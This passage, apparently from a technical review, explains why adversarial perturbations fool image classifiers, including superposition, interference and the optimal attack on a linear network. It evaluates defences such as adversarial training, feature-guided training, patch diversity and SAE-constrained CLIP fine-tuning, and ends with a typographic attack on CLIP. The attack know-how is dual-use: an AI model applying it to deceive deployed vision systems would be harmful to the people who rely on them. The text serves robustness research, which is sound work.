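| Texture reduced | 98% | 80% | 87% | 95% |
| Colour removed | 100% | 92% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. However, the images lost more shape than texture. By the team's own measures, the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape, while a similar smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture. Shuffling also creates false edges between the squares. The comparison between rows is therefore weaker than the comparison between columns, which uses the same pictures for people and networks. The basic ResNet-50 clearly depended on intact local shape far more than people did, and better training removed much of the difference.

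The features a network relies on also depend on its training images. Networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

Neither study tested adversarial perturbations. A feature that matters for ordinary accuracy may be hard to change with a small perturbation, so attacks may exploit something else. The debate has still influenced attack design. Huang and colleagues note that the texture account led many attackers to focus on surface patterns, and they cite the newer findings to support breaking up local shapes on clothing.

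### Fine and coarse detail

An image can be separated into low spatial frequencies, which are broad changes in brightness and colour, and high spatial frequencies, which are fine detail. Engstrom and colleagues describe experiments in which models learned to classify images from the high frequencies alone, although these can look meaningless to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may not recognise non-robust features because they can't grasp fine patterns spread across a whole image.

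Non-robust features are not simply fine detail. When Goh compared trucks with frogs in CIFAR-10, the high-frequency features were less robust but also less useful. Work that Huang and colleagues cite found that smooth, low-frequency perturbations transfer better between models, perhaps because fine detail is more specific to one model. That would also help explain why shapes emerge when researchers average perturbations over many models.

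### What each explanation predicts about appearance

| What the attack exploits | Expected look of the perturbation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Useful patterns that people can't recognise | Static, but with a component that recurs across models | New classifiers learn the true classes from PGD perturbations |
| Quirks of a single network | Static that disappears in an average over models | Nakkiran's attacks neither transfer nor teach |
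| Features that people use | Outlines or parts of objects under noise | People named 80.7% of averaged, untargeted perturbations |
| Small patterns entangled with recognisable ones | Fragments of edges or markings near the object's parts | No naming test so far |
| Texture | The target's surface pattern, repeated over object and background | Universal perturbations repeat, but often look unlike their target |
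| Local shape | Short contours, broken or added, mostly on the object | Perturbations do more harm inside the object's outline, but texture is there too |
| High frequencies | Fine speckle that blurring would remove | Most single-model perturbations look like this |

Several of these can be true of the same perturbation, because PGD follows any direction that raises the loss. To distinguish between the first two rows, researchers can relabel the attacked images and train a new classifier on them, because only useful patterns would help it recognise clean photographs. Appearance alone isn't enough, since in both cases a perturbation made using a single model would look like static.

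## Explanations from how networks store features

The training data can explain which patterns a network learns, but not why slightly changing many unrelated patterns at once should produce one particular wrong answer. A possible reason is that a network often has more features to store than it has room for, so the features overlap, and an attacker can exploit the overlaps.

### Superposition and interference

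The numbers that a layer produces can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many researchers think that features correspond to directions in this space. If "striped fur" is one direction, a picture with more striped fur gives a point further along it. Later layers detect the feature by computing how far along that direction the point lies.

A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another. A network that stores more features than that is using superposition, and some of its directions must overlap. Suppose that feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1. The network's reading of feature $j$ is then

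$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the feature's real strength, and the sum is interference from the other features. The overlap $v_j\cdot v_i$ is 0 for directions at right angles, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed when a network stores more features than it has dimensions, despite the interference this causes. They trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features that are rarely present together rarely interfere, so storing the extra features helps the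 network more than the interference hurts it.

Large image classifiers face a similar constraint. Stevinson and colleagues point out that a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet computes 1,000 class scores from only 512 numbers.

On ordinary images, a network can remove small false readings by ignoring anything below a threshold. But Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, note that this works only while the total interference stays small. If 500 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, and an attacker raises each of them by 0.02, each adds only 0.001 to the target's reading, but together they add 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same kind of accumulation for pixels.

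### The best attack on a linear network

Stevinson and colleagues worked out the most damaging perturbation for a network with two linear steps. The first step compresses the input $x$ into a shorter vector, $h=Wx$, where column $i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that stores entry $x_i$. The second step gives each class $c$ a score, $z_c=w_c\cdot h$, where $w_c$ is the readout direction for that class.

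To change the answer from class $j$ to class $k$, the attacker has to raise $z_k-z_j$. A perturbation δ changes $h$ by $W\delta$, so it changes this difference by

$$(w_k-w_j)^\top W\delta=\delta\cdot g,\qquad g=W^\top(w_k-w_j)$$

Among all perturbations of a given length, the one that points in the same direction as $g$ makes this product largest. The best attack is therefore

$$\delta\propto W^\top(w_k-w_j)$$

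If the budget limits each entry separately, the attacker instead moves every entry by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of the corresponding entry of $g$. Either way, entry $i$ of $g$ measures how much the direction for input $i$ overlaps with $w_k-w_j$. The attacker changes every input that overlaps, even those irrelevant to both classes.

For example, a network might have to choose between four classes. Its input is one number per class, which gives the evidence for that class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has only two dimensions, so it stores the classes at right angles around a circle, with class 3 opposite class 1 and class 4 opposite class 2. It uses the same direction to store a class and to read it.

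| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Evidence | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Score | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Overlap with $w_2-w_1=(-1,1)$ | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Evidence after changes of 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Score after the attack | 0.68 | 0.72 | −0.68 | −0.72 |

The network now outputs class 2, although class 1 still has the most evidence. Class 1 was ahead by 0.2, but the attack shifted the difference by 0.24. Half of that shift came from the evidence for classes 3 and 4, which should not affect the choice between classes 1 and 2.

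With four dimensions, each class can have its own axis, and its score equals its evidence. The same attack gives scores of 0.94 and 0.86, so the network still chooses class 1. An attacker can make class 2 win only by giving it more evidence than class 1, and then class 2 is the correct answer. No adversarial example is therefore possible, however large the change. With two dimensions, any change of more than 0.05 and less than 0.10 per entry produces an adversarial example.

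The arrangement of the class directions matters as well as the amount of compression. If classes 2 and 3 swapped directions, the same perturbation would make the network choose class 3. Classes 1 and 2 would then point in opposite directions, so the network would choose class 2 over class 1 only if class 2 had more evidence.

### Tests on a task with known answers

Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on a task of this kind, with up to 90 classes. They could recalculate the correct class after each attack, so they could tell a real adversarial example from an input whose true class had changed.

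They attacked the networks with PGD and compared the successful perturbations with the directions given by the formula. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions it was 0.00.

This agreement is partly expected, because in a linear network the gradient that PGD follows is a weighted sum of terms $W^\top(w_k-w_j)$, one for each rival class. A high similarity is therefore mostly evidence that one rival's term usually dominates the sum. Attacks without access to the gradient are a better test. With 90 classes, an attack that estimates the gradient by trial and error reached a similarity of 0.79, and the Square attack reached 0.55.

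When the team removed the compression by giving the network as many dimensions as classes, they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts at any budget they tried. With only two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. Some of this fall might come from the larger number of rival classes, but networks with ten classes in five dimensions still had 87.2% robust accuracy, so crowding the classes into few dimensions seems to matter more.

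The team also forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then left the evidence for that class unchanged, as the formula predicts.

These experiments show that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues do not claim that it is necessary. Networks with random weights are also vulnerable, even though they have learned no features to store.

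### Why attacks transfer

If interference determines the best attack, networks that arrange their features similarly should be vulnerable to the same perturbations. To test this, Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points and varied how often evidence for different classes appeared in the same input. They expected a network to prevent interference between features that often occur together, so stronger correlations in the data should leave fewer possible arrangements.

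When the classes were unrelated, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. When classes tended to occur in pairs, 33% transferred. When the correlations fixed the order of all the classes around the circle, the networks arranged them almost identically, and 98% transferred.

If a rotation $Q$ turns all of one network's feature directions into another's, the two networks have the same best attack. The best attack on the second network is $(QW)^\top(Qw_k-Qw_j)$, which equals the best attack on the first, $W^\top(w_k-w_j)$, because $Q^\top Q$ is the identity. However, two such networks give the same scores for every input, so they would have to share their attacks anyway.

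Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, make this point more generally. Two networks that compute the same function share every attack on their inputs, even if their internal geometry differs. They also trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting points. Perturbations of the images transferred well between the networks, but perturbations added directly to their internal activity mostly did not. Similar geometry can therefore give networks the same weaknesses, but attacks can also transfer without it.

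### Cause and effect in toy models

Gorton and Lewis asked whether changing superposition changes robustness, and vice versa. Their networks compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructed them. They measured vulnerability by how much an attack increased the reconstruction error when its size was limited to 10% of the average input's size.

Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was present. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them per dimension and became more vulnerable. Elhage and colleagues had seen the same relationship with a different attack, with vulnerability more than tripling in their networks. A weakness of this method is that it changes the test data along with the network. Gorton and Lewis argue that rarer features should, if anything, make a network harder to attack, so the real effect of superposition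 may be larger.

Conversely, adversarial training made the networks less vulnerable and reduced the number of features they stored per dimension. In the pair examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

The amount of superposition only partly explained the networks' vulnerability. Vulnerability dipped when the networks stored features in opposite pairs, even though superposition was increasing. The adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than their level of superposition would predict. The arrangement of features also seems to matter.

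Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same kind of network to find out which features adversarial training removes. In one experiment, 30 of the 100 features were strong and 70 were weak, and the weak ones represented the non-robust features of the previous section. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features, even when an ordinary network kept all 100. This suggests that the two explanations might fit together, with robust training discarding fragile features and leaving more room for the rest.

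The design made this result likely, though. The weak features were 30 times smaller than the strong ones, so ignoring them barely increased the reconstruction error. The attack budget was also several times larger than any weak feature could be. Non-robust features in photographs may be much more useful to a classifier, so ignoring them could increase its error more.

### Traces in image classifiers

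Real classifiers have many non-linear layers, and nobody has a full list of their features. Stevinson and colleagues therefore studied only the last step, where the direction for each class is known. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with an extra narrow layer just before the class scores, and varied its width from two to ten numbers.

For each successful attack, the researchers calculated two profiles. One measured how much the perturbation raised or lowered each class's score. The other used only the class directions, and measured how much each overlapped with the target's direction minus the original class's direction. They compared the profiles without the original and target classes, since an attack has to change those two scores. In one example, a perturbation that made the model classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered it for "horse", as the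 overlaps predicted.

The table shows the results with a budget of 2/255.

| Width of the narrow layer | Correlation between the profiles | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Low accuracy doesn't explain the narrowest network's high correlation, because a ResNet-50 with a two-number layer classified 94.5% of clean images correctly and still had a correlation of 0.80. But the pattern is partly due to arithmetic. If all ten scores depend on the same two numbers, an attacker can hardly change one score without changing the others.

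The last column shows that the attacks worked about equally well at every width, so reducing the overlap between classes did not make the networks noticeably more robust. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the vulnerability isn't just due to reduced capacity. But the figures are also evidence against interference between classes in the last layer being the main source of vulnerability in these networks. That interference predicts how an attack affects the other classes, not how often the attack succeeds. Interference between features in earlier layers could still be important, but this experiment did not measure it.

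Weight decay, a standard training technique that keeps weights small, can also compress a network without a narrow layer by making it use fewer of its dimensions. The team trained transformers with 384 dimensions and counted how many were needed to capture 95% of the variation in the network's activity. As they increased the weight decay, this number fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the profiles rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that ordinary training choices may create vulnerabilities. That is plausible, but the correlation again describes the form of the attacks and doesn't measure how often they succeed.

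Gorton and Lewis's evidence is less direct because they had no way to change superposition in a real classifier. Instead, they compared ResNet-18 networks that had received different amounts of adversarial training on ImageNet. They trained sparse autoencoders to reconstruct each network's internal activity from a fixed number of active features. The reconstruction error was smaller for more robust networks.

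They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that a few strong features dominate a robust network's activity, which would make that activity easier to reconstruct regardless of how much the features overlap.

They also found that PGD attacks increased the number of active features in the last stage of an ordinary ResNet-18 from 126 to 351. An attack that works by activating many overlapping features should have this effect. But a sparse autoencoder may also respond oddly to activity unlike its training data. A one-step attack also raised the number only to 128.

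### Evidence that robust networks can store more features

If robustness required giving up superposition, adversarial training should always reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it doesn't. They used sparse autoencoders to estimate the effective number of features in a layer:

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

Here $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the layer's total activity. $F$ is 100 if 100 features are equally active, and close to 1 if one feature accounts for nearly all the activity. The amount of superposition is $F$ divided by the number of neurons.

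On simple two-class tasks, adversarial training increased the number of features by up to 100%. On ten-class tasks it reduced the number by up to 60%. The reduction was smaller in wider networks, and the widest single-layer networks gained features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features while the deep layers gained up to four times as many. The team concludes that adversarial training adds defensive features when a network has spare capacity and otherwise forces it to use fewer features.

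This could explain why Gorton and Lewis found signs of a reduction. They used the same architecture on ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes leave less spare capacity. The two teams also used different measures, and neither team directly measured how harmful the overlaps were. A robust network might store more features but arrange them so that they interfere less, as the dip for opposite pairs suggests. Bereska and colleagues recommend using their measure to compare networks rather than to count features.

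In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) saw little change in sparse features after further training. But they trained on blur and random noise instead of attacks, so this third result doesn't settle the matter.

### Static with a pattern, and visible shapes

Interference could explain why a perturbation can look like static and still follow a rule. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an attack changes many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. A person would see no object in the sum of those changes, but someone who knew the network's feature directions could predict which class scores the attack would raise and lower.

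In the transformers that Stevinson and colleagues trained from scratch, classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, had overlapping directions, and much the same pattern appeared in networks with different initial weights. But when they used a transformer already trained on millions of other images, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%, and the pattern disappeared. The class directions were about equally far apart, and their arrangement varied between training runs. The overlaps seem to come from classes that a network can't easily distinguish, so related classes don't always interfere with each other.

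The same perturbation can exploit interference and contribute to the object outlines that Menn and colleagues found by averaging perturbations over many models, because the formula for the best attack also requires weakening the evidence for the original class. But only the interference account predicts changes to the evidence for unrelated classes, such as classes 3 and 4 in the example above. Averaging over many models would tend to remove those changes wherever the models arrange their features differently. The visible outline could therefore be the part of the attack that depends least on how any one network stores its features.

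To separate the two accounts, researchers would have to change the storage without changing the photographs:

1. Train two families of classifiers on the same images, each with a narrow last layer and class directions fixed in advance. In one family, "truck" overlaps with "ship", and in the other it overlaps with "frog".
2. Attack every network and average the perturbations for each photograph within each family. Ask people who don't know which family an average came from to name what they see.
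3. Make two new perturbations of equal strength. One keeps the visible shape but leaves the scores of all unrelated classes unchanged. The other shifts those scores as the overlaps predict, but contains nothing of the averaged shape.
4. Test both on new networks from each family, along with a scrambled version of the shape and random noise of the same strength.

If the perturbations fool the networks mainly through the visible shape, people should see the same object in both averages, and the shape should fool both families about equally well. If they work mainly through interference, the perturbation without the shape should fool the family it was made for and lose much of its effect on the other. If both perturbations succeed part of the time, shape and interference would each contribute. Fixing the class directions controls only the last layer, so even if the results clearly favored the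 visible shape, there could still be interference in earlier layers.

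## Using the patterns to change training

Adversarial training works the same way whichever explanation of the patterns is right, so anyone who wants to use the patterns in training has to show that interpreting them adds a benefit beyond adversarial training alone.

### Training on attacks without interpreting them

Adversarial training minimises the average loss under the worst perturbation within the budget. At each training step, PGD alters a batch of images to raise the loss while the weights stay fixed, which approximates the worst perturbation. The program then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, using their correct labels. It has to make new perturbations at every step, because those made for the old weights may not fool the updated model. With ten PGD steps, each weight update needs ten gradients for the pixels and one for the weights, so training takes roughly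 eleven times as much computing as usual.

Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on clean images. The earlier example of cats and dogs shows why. Ear shape was a robust measurement, and a faint pattern in the fur was more reliable but easy to reverse. Suppose the two vary independently and follow normal distributions. A classifier that combines them in the best way for clean images gets 98.7% of those images right, while one that uses only ear shape gets 84.1% right. If an attacker can shift each measurement by 0.3, the first classifier's accuracy falls to 28.1% and the second's only to 75.8%. Ignoring the fur pattern makes the second classifier much more robust, but it also removes information that helps on clean images.

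### Current scores

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, describes a public ranking of robust classifiers. The ranking tests them with AutoAttack, a set of strong standard attacks, and lists a lower score if someone finds a better attack. It generally accepts only networks that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation while classifying, because networks that break these rules often just make attacks harder to compute.

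The table shows some CIFAR-10 results as of April 2026, with a budget of 8/255. The third and fourth rows are two versions of one design from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020). The fifth is from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), and the last, by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), has the highest score in the ranking.

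| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2020 design, standard training images | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 design, extra training images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 network, 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

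Extra images alone raised the 2020 design's robust accuracy by almost nine points and its clean accuracy by almost six. No one had to interpret a perturbation to get these gains. The second-ranked network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but only 73.10% under an attack adapted to it.

The best network's clean accuracy is only about one point below the ordinary network's, but the ordinary network is much smaller and was trained without synthetic images, so this gap understates the accuracy lost by making a network robust. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and reports a substantial loss of clean accuracy.

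In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues developed scaling laws, formulas that relate a network's robustness to the scale of its training. They also reported that some of the attacks that fooled the network misled people too. In those cases, as with some of Gaziv and colleagues' images, the network's answer may be the right one, so a score of 100% is not a sensible target at this perturbation budget.

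On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, *VanillaBench* reports robust accuracies of 26% to 64% and clean accuracies of 50% to 84%. These figures are only a rough guide to the best networks. The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in *VanillaBench* is 64%, about ten points below the highest in RobustBench, so it must use a different selection of networks or a different test.

The choice of attack also affects these scores. Reznik and colleagues tested robust ImageNet networks with both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack. For the 11 networks with clean accuracies between 69.6% and 79.1%, AutoAttack gave scores 2.3 to 6.0 points lower than PGD did. A defence tested only with PGD may therefore look several points better than it is.

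### What interpretation has to beat

Suppose engineers learn from a copy/paste test that cats make their network classify envelopes as cartons. They add 500 correctly labelled photographs of envelopes with cats to the training data, and the error becomes rarer. This could be because the network no longer associates cats with cartons. It could also be because the network was trained on 500 more envelopes, or because some of those envelopes were partly covered by another object.

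To tell whether the description helps, engineers would need to compare the network with a second one that gets the same amount of attack data made without the description. They could run ordinary attacks on 500 other photographs of envelopes and train the second network on those for just as long. A third network could train on envelopes with unrelated objects, to check whether it matters that the object is a cat. Engineers would then have to test all three networks with new attacks, because a network can learn to resist the attacks in its training data and remain vulnerable to others.

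Even if the networks did equally well against attacks, interpretation could still be useful, for instance if the guided network lost less clean accuracy or needed fewer images. But the engineers would have to measure those benefits against the same unguided network.

### Training on feature-level attacks

Casper and colleagues suggested training on the objects and textures that their image generator produced. Adversarial training works best against the kind of attack it uses. These feature-level attacks are very different from pixel noise, so training on them as well might protect a network against a wider range of failures.

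They tried this on five pairs of similar classes, such as lions and tigers, or frying pans and woks. For each pair and each kind of attack, they generated 1,024 images, half with an attack and half without, so that the network couldn't choose a class just because a patch was present. They then trained the network to tell the two classes apart.

Accuracy rose on average by 60 percentage points for patches, 32 for region attacks and 33 for channel attacks, which change a quarter of the channels in one of the generator's layers and mainly alter the picture's texture. The gains ranged from 13 points for channel attacks on alligators and crocodiles to 69 for patches on scuba divers and snorkels.

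Some of these gains are too large for a test in which half the images are clean. A network that classified the clean half correctly would start at about 50% even if every attack succeeded, so it could gain at most about 50 points. The figures therefore probably cover only attacked images and leave out any change in accuracy on clean ones.

Casper and colleagues also do not report results for a network trained on the same number of ordinary pixel patches, so the gain could come from training on any strong patch. They do not report attacking the retrained network again or testing it on a kind of attack left out of its training. They call the result a promising sign, but warn that making and screening good feature-level attacks could be too slow for large-scale training.

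### Guiding the network towards the object

People can also use an explanation to tell a network which parts of an image to rely on. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, combined this idea with PGD attacks. They used a heat-map method called Grad-CAM and trained the network to minimise

$$L_{\text{class}}+\lambda_1\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)+\lambda_4\big\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x+\delta)\big\|_2\Big]+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(\Phi(x),M(x)\big)+\lambda_3L_{\text{reg}}$$

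$L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual loss on clean images. The KL term is large when the attack changes the class probabilities $f(x)$, and the next term is large when the attack changes the heat map $\Phi(x)$. The BCE term measures how far the heat map is from a guide map $M(x)$, meant to mark the important parts of the image. $L_{\text{reg}}$ covers training on blends of two images from the same class and favours small heat maps.

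The team used a greyscale copy of the photograph as the guide map so that people wouldn't have to outline objects. Bright areas therefore count as important, whether they belong to a dog or to the sky behind it.

The team trained ResNet-50 networks on eight sets of photographs, four of them from wildlife cameras, and attacked the networks with ten-step PGD at a budget of 0.02, or about 5/255. Their method was far more robust than the rival methods, but the rivals did not include ordinary PGD training. The team also removed the attacks or the guide map from their own method, which is a better test. The table gives averages over seven of the eight sets, leaving out Caltech101, which was by far the easiest.

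| Part of the method used | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 82.9% | 9.5% |
| Guide map without attacks | 84.9% | 17.4% |
| Attacks without guide map | 82.4% | 52.5% |
| Both | 83.7% | 50.5% |

Nearly all the robustness came from training on attacks. Adding the guide map to the attacks raised clean accuracy by about one point and lowered accuracy under attack by about two. On Caltech101, it raised accuracy under attack from 97.3% to 98.2%. These small differences could partly be due to chance in training, and they don't suggest that the guide map made the networks more robust.

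Of the attempts described here to improve robustness to optimised attacks, this one comes closest to the decisive comparison. It is still incomplete, because even the version without the guide map kept the term that stabilises the heat map and so was not ordinary adversarial training.

Chen and colleagues accept that attacks alone may be a reasonable choice when nobody needs an explanation, but argue that the guide map improves the network's explanations. One of their measures is how much the network's confidence falls when they remove the area highlighted in the heat map. A larger fall means the network relied more on that area. By this measure, adding the guide map to the attacks improved the explanations on four of the eight sets and made them worse on the other four.

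They also tried attacks they had not used in training, including one that alters images with a diffusion model. Their full method again did better than the other methods, or nearly as well as the best of them. But they did not test it without the guide map against these attacks, so it is unknown how much the map helped. Stronger attacks reduced every method's accuracy. On the wildlife photographs, the full method's accuracy fell to about 10% to 20% at high PGD budgets.

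Replacing the greyscale copies with guide maps made by people gave a more encouraging result. The network's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 56.8% on one set of photographs it had not trained on, and from 39.0% to 45.4% on another. This suggests that information about which parts of an image matter can improve a network's accuracy on unfamiliar pictures. The test images were clean, however, so the result is not evidence of robustness to attacks.

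### More varied patches for object detectors

One way to use patterns to improve an object detector is to train it on many different adversarial patches. This doesn't slow the detector down in use, unlike defences that clean up images at run time. The obstacle is that the patches take a long time to make. Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, needed 49.4 hours to make one in the usual way, by repeatedly going through all the photographs available to the attacker.

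Their method, incremental patch generation, works on a random sample of about 550 photographs at a time. After 200 passes through the sample, it saves the patch, draws a new sample and continues from the same patch. It made 25 patches in 112.6 hours, about one every four and a half hours. These patches had an average success rate of 60.0%, slightly lower than the ordinary patch's 66.9%.

The team put 50 such patches on training photographs and retrained a YOLOv5 detector on an equal mix of clean and patched images. Its AP on clean images, by a measure that accepts fairly loose boxes, fell only slightly, from 0.658 to 0.655. The table shows the share of objects the detector missed when the images contained patches.

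| Detector | Random-noise patches | Optimised patches |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 52.5% | 62.1% |
| After retraining, patches used in training | 17.8% | 16.2% |
| After retraining, newly made patches | 17.8% | 58.8% |

The most important result, in the last row, is that the retrained detector missed almost as many objects as before when the team ran a new attack on it. Apparently, training had taught it to cope with partly covered objects and with those 50 patches, but had done little to fix the weaknesses a new search could find.

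Even the improvement on familiar patches is uncertain. By a stricter AP measure, the retrained detector scored 0.755 on images with familiar patches but 0.468 on clean ones. Covering part of an image should not make objects easier to detect, so the two tests probably used different images or scoring.

Lee and colleagues argue that their incremental patches cover a wider range of the detector's weaknesses, because the activity they cause inside it is more spread out in a two-dimensional plot. But nobody described the patterns in the patches, so the study tests whether variety helps training rather than whether interpreting the patterns does. It also doesn't include a detector trained on ordinary patches for comparison. Making 50 of those would take more than three months at the team's speed. It would be more practical to give both methods equal computing time, since the 225 hours needed for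 50 incremental patches would be enough for four or five ordinary ones.

### Limiting which features can change

Another approach works with the features inside the network instead of the images. CLIP, the model that matches images with captions, performs well on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, often weakens this ability. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, tried to prevent this by limiting which features fine-tuning could change.

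They first trained a sparse autoencoder on the original CLIP. It described each image using 16 active features out of a possible 2,048. During fine-tuning, they added two penalties to the usual loss:

$$\lambda_1\left\|\Delta r-W\,\Delta s\right\|_2^2+\frac{\lambda_2}{p}\sum_{k:\,s_k^{0}=0}\left|s_k\right|$$

$\Delta r$ is the change in the list of numbers that CLIP produces for an image, $\Delta s$ is the change in the strengths of its features, and $W$ converts features back into that list. The first penalty discourages changes that the features can't describe. In the second penalty, $s_k^0$ and $s_k$ are the strengths of feature $k$ before and after fine-tuning, and $p$ is the number of features. This penalty discourages the network from activating features that were inactive for the same image in the original CLIP.

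The network can still make active features stronger or weaker. For example, the original CLIP classified a picture of a pirate ship as a schooner. After fine-tuning, the "schooner" feature was still active, but the "pirate ship" feature had become stronger and the model classified the picture correctly.

Morelli and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on four related sets of images, including sketches and unusually difficult photographs. For comparison, they also tried penalizing any change to CLIP's output, which requires no knowledge of the model's features.

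| Fine-tuning | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on the four other sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| Plain penalty on any change | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| Penalties based on sparse features | 82.9% | 64.6% |

The third row shows that guidance contributed almost nothing to the gain of more than five points over ordinary fine-tuning. Like the decisive comparison, it compares a guided and an unguided penalty applied to the same training images. Morelli and colleagues call the performance gain over the unguided penalty marginal and say that the main benefit is more control over what changes.

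The features may help more when the original CLIP is poor at the task. On wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations, the sparse-feature method scored 38.1 and the plain penalty scored 34.7, on a measure that gives every species equal weight. The sparse-feature method's score had a standard deviation of 1.6 across training runs, so the difference is suggestive but not conclusive.

The method also depends on the autoencoder's settings. When the team allowed 32 active features instead of 16, without adjusting the penalties to match, accuracy on one of the four other sets fell from 78.5% to 72.0%. Features that people can name are evidently not enough to make the penalties work well.

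All these tests used naturally occurring changes in the images. A network that recognises a sketch of a pirate ship could still fail under a PGD attack, so the results don't show whether sparse features can protect CLIP from an attacker.

### Blur and noise

The benefits of training can be specific to the kind of distortion used. In a simpler experiment, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a vision transformer on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with either blur or random noise added. The original network correctly classified 64.9% of 1,000 new photographs with strong blur. Training on mild blur raised this to 72.5%, and training on strong blur to 75.3%. Training on noise likewise improved accuracy on noisy photographs, but each kind of training made little or no difference to accuracy on the other kind of distortion. Accuracy on clean photographs barely changed.

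Every network trained on the same number of photographs, so the differences must come from the kind of change rather than the amount of data. The experiment shows that training on one corruption may not help with another. But the blur and noise were not optimised to fool the network, so the experiment doesn't show how well training on one optimised attack would protect against another.

The evidence that sparse features changed little comes from the next-to-last layer. The team measured how similar each photograph's active features were to those of its corrupted copy, and the distribution of similarities was almost the same before and after training.

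A possible reason is that the network already had most of the features it needed. The original network's ten most likely answers included the correct one for 90.3% of the blurred photographs, and training on strong blur raised this only to 95.4%. After training, the correct answer also tended to emerge in an earlier layer. The network may therefore have learned to use its existing features better. But two networks can have similar distributions and still differ in individual features, so this explanation is tentative.

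Networks trained on optimised attacks can also do worse than ordinary networks on particular corruptions. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images covered in heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks correctly classified between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training helps on average across the standard set of corruptions, so an engineer who checked only the average would miss the problem with fog.

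## Using the patterns to detect or suppress attacks in a running model

Engineers can't always retrain a model, because retraining may be too expensive or the model may belong to someone else. They can instead leave the weights unchanged and handle an attack as the image comes in, by blurring part of the image, weakening the model's response to it or raising an alarm. A pattern that people can name should help, because engineers then know what to look for.

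### Written words as attacks

The easiest attack pattern to name is a written word. CLIP learns from photographs and their captions, and so learns to read text in images as well as to recognise objects. In a typographic attack, someone adds the name of the wrong object to a scene. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the word "iPod" was printed eight times over a photograph of a meerkat. CLIP was 95.5% confident that the photograph showed an iPod and 0.2% confident that it showed a meerkat.

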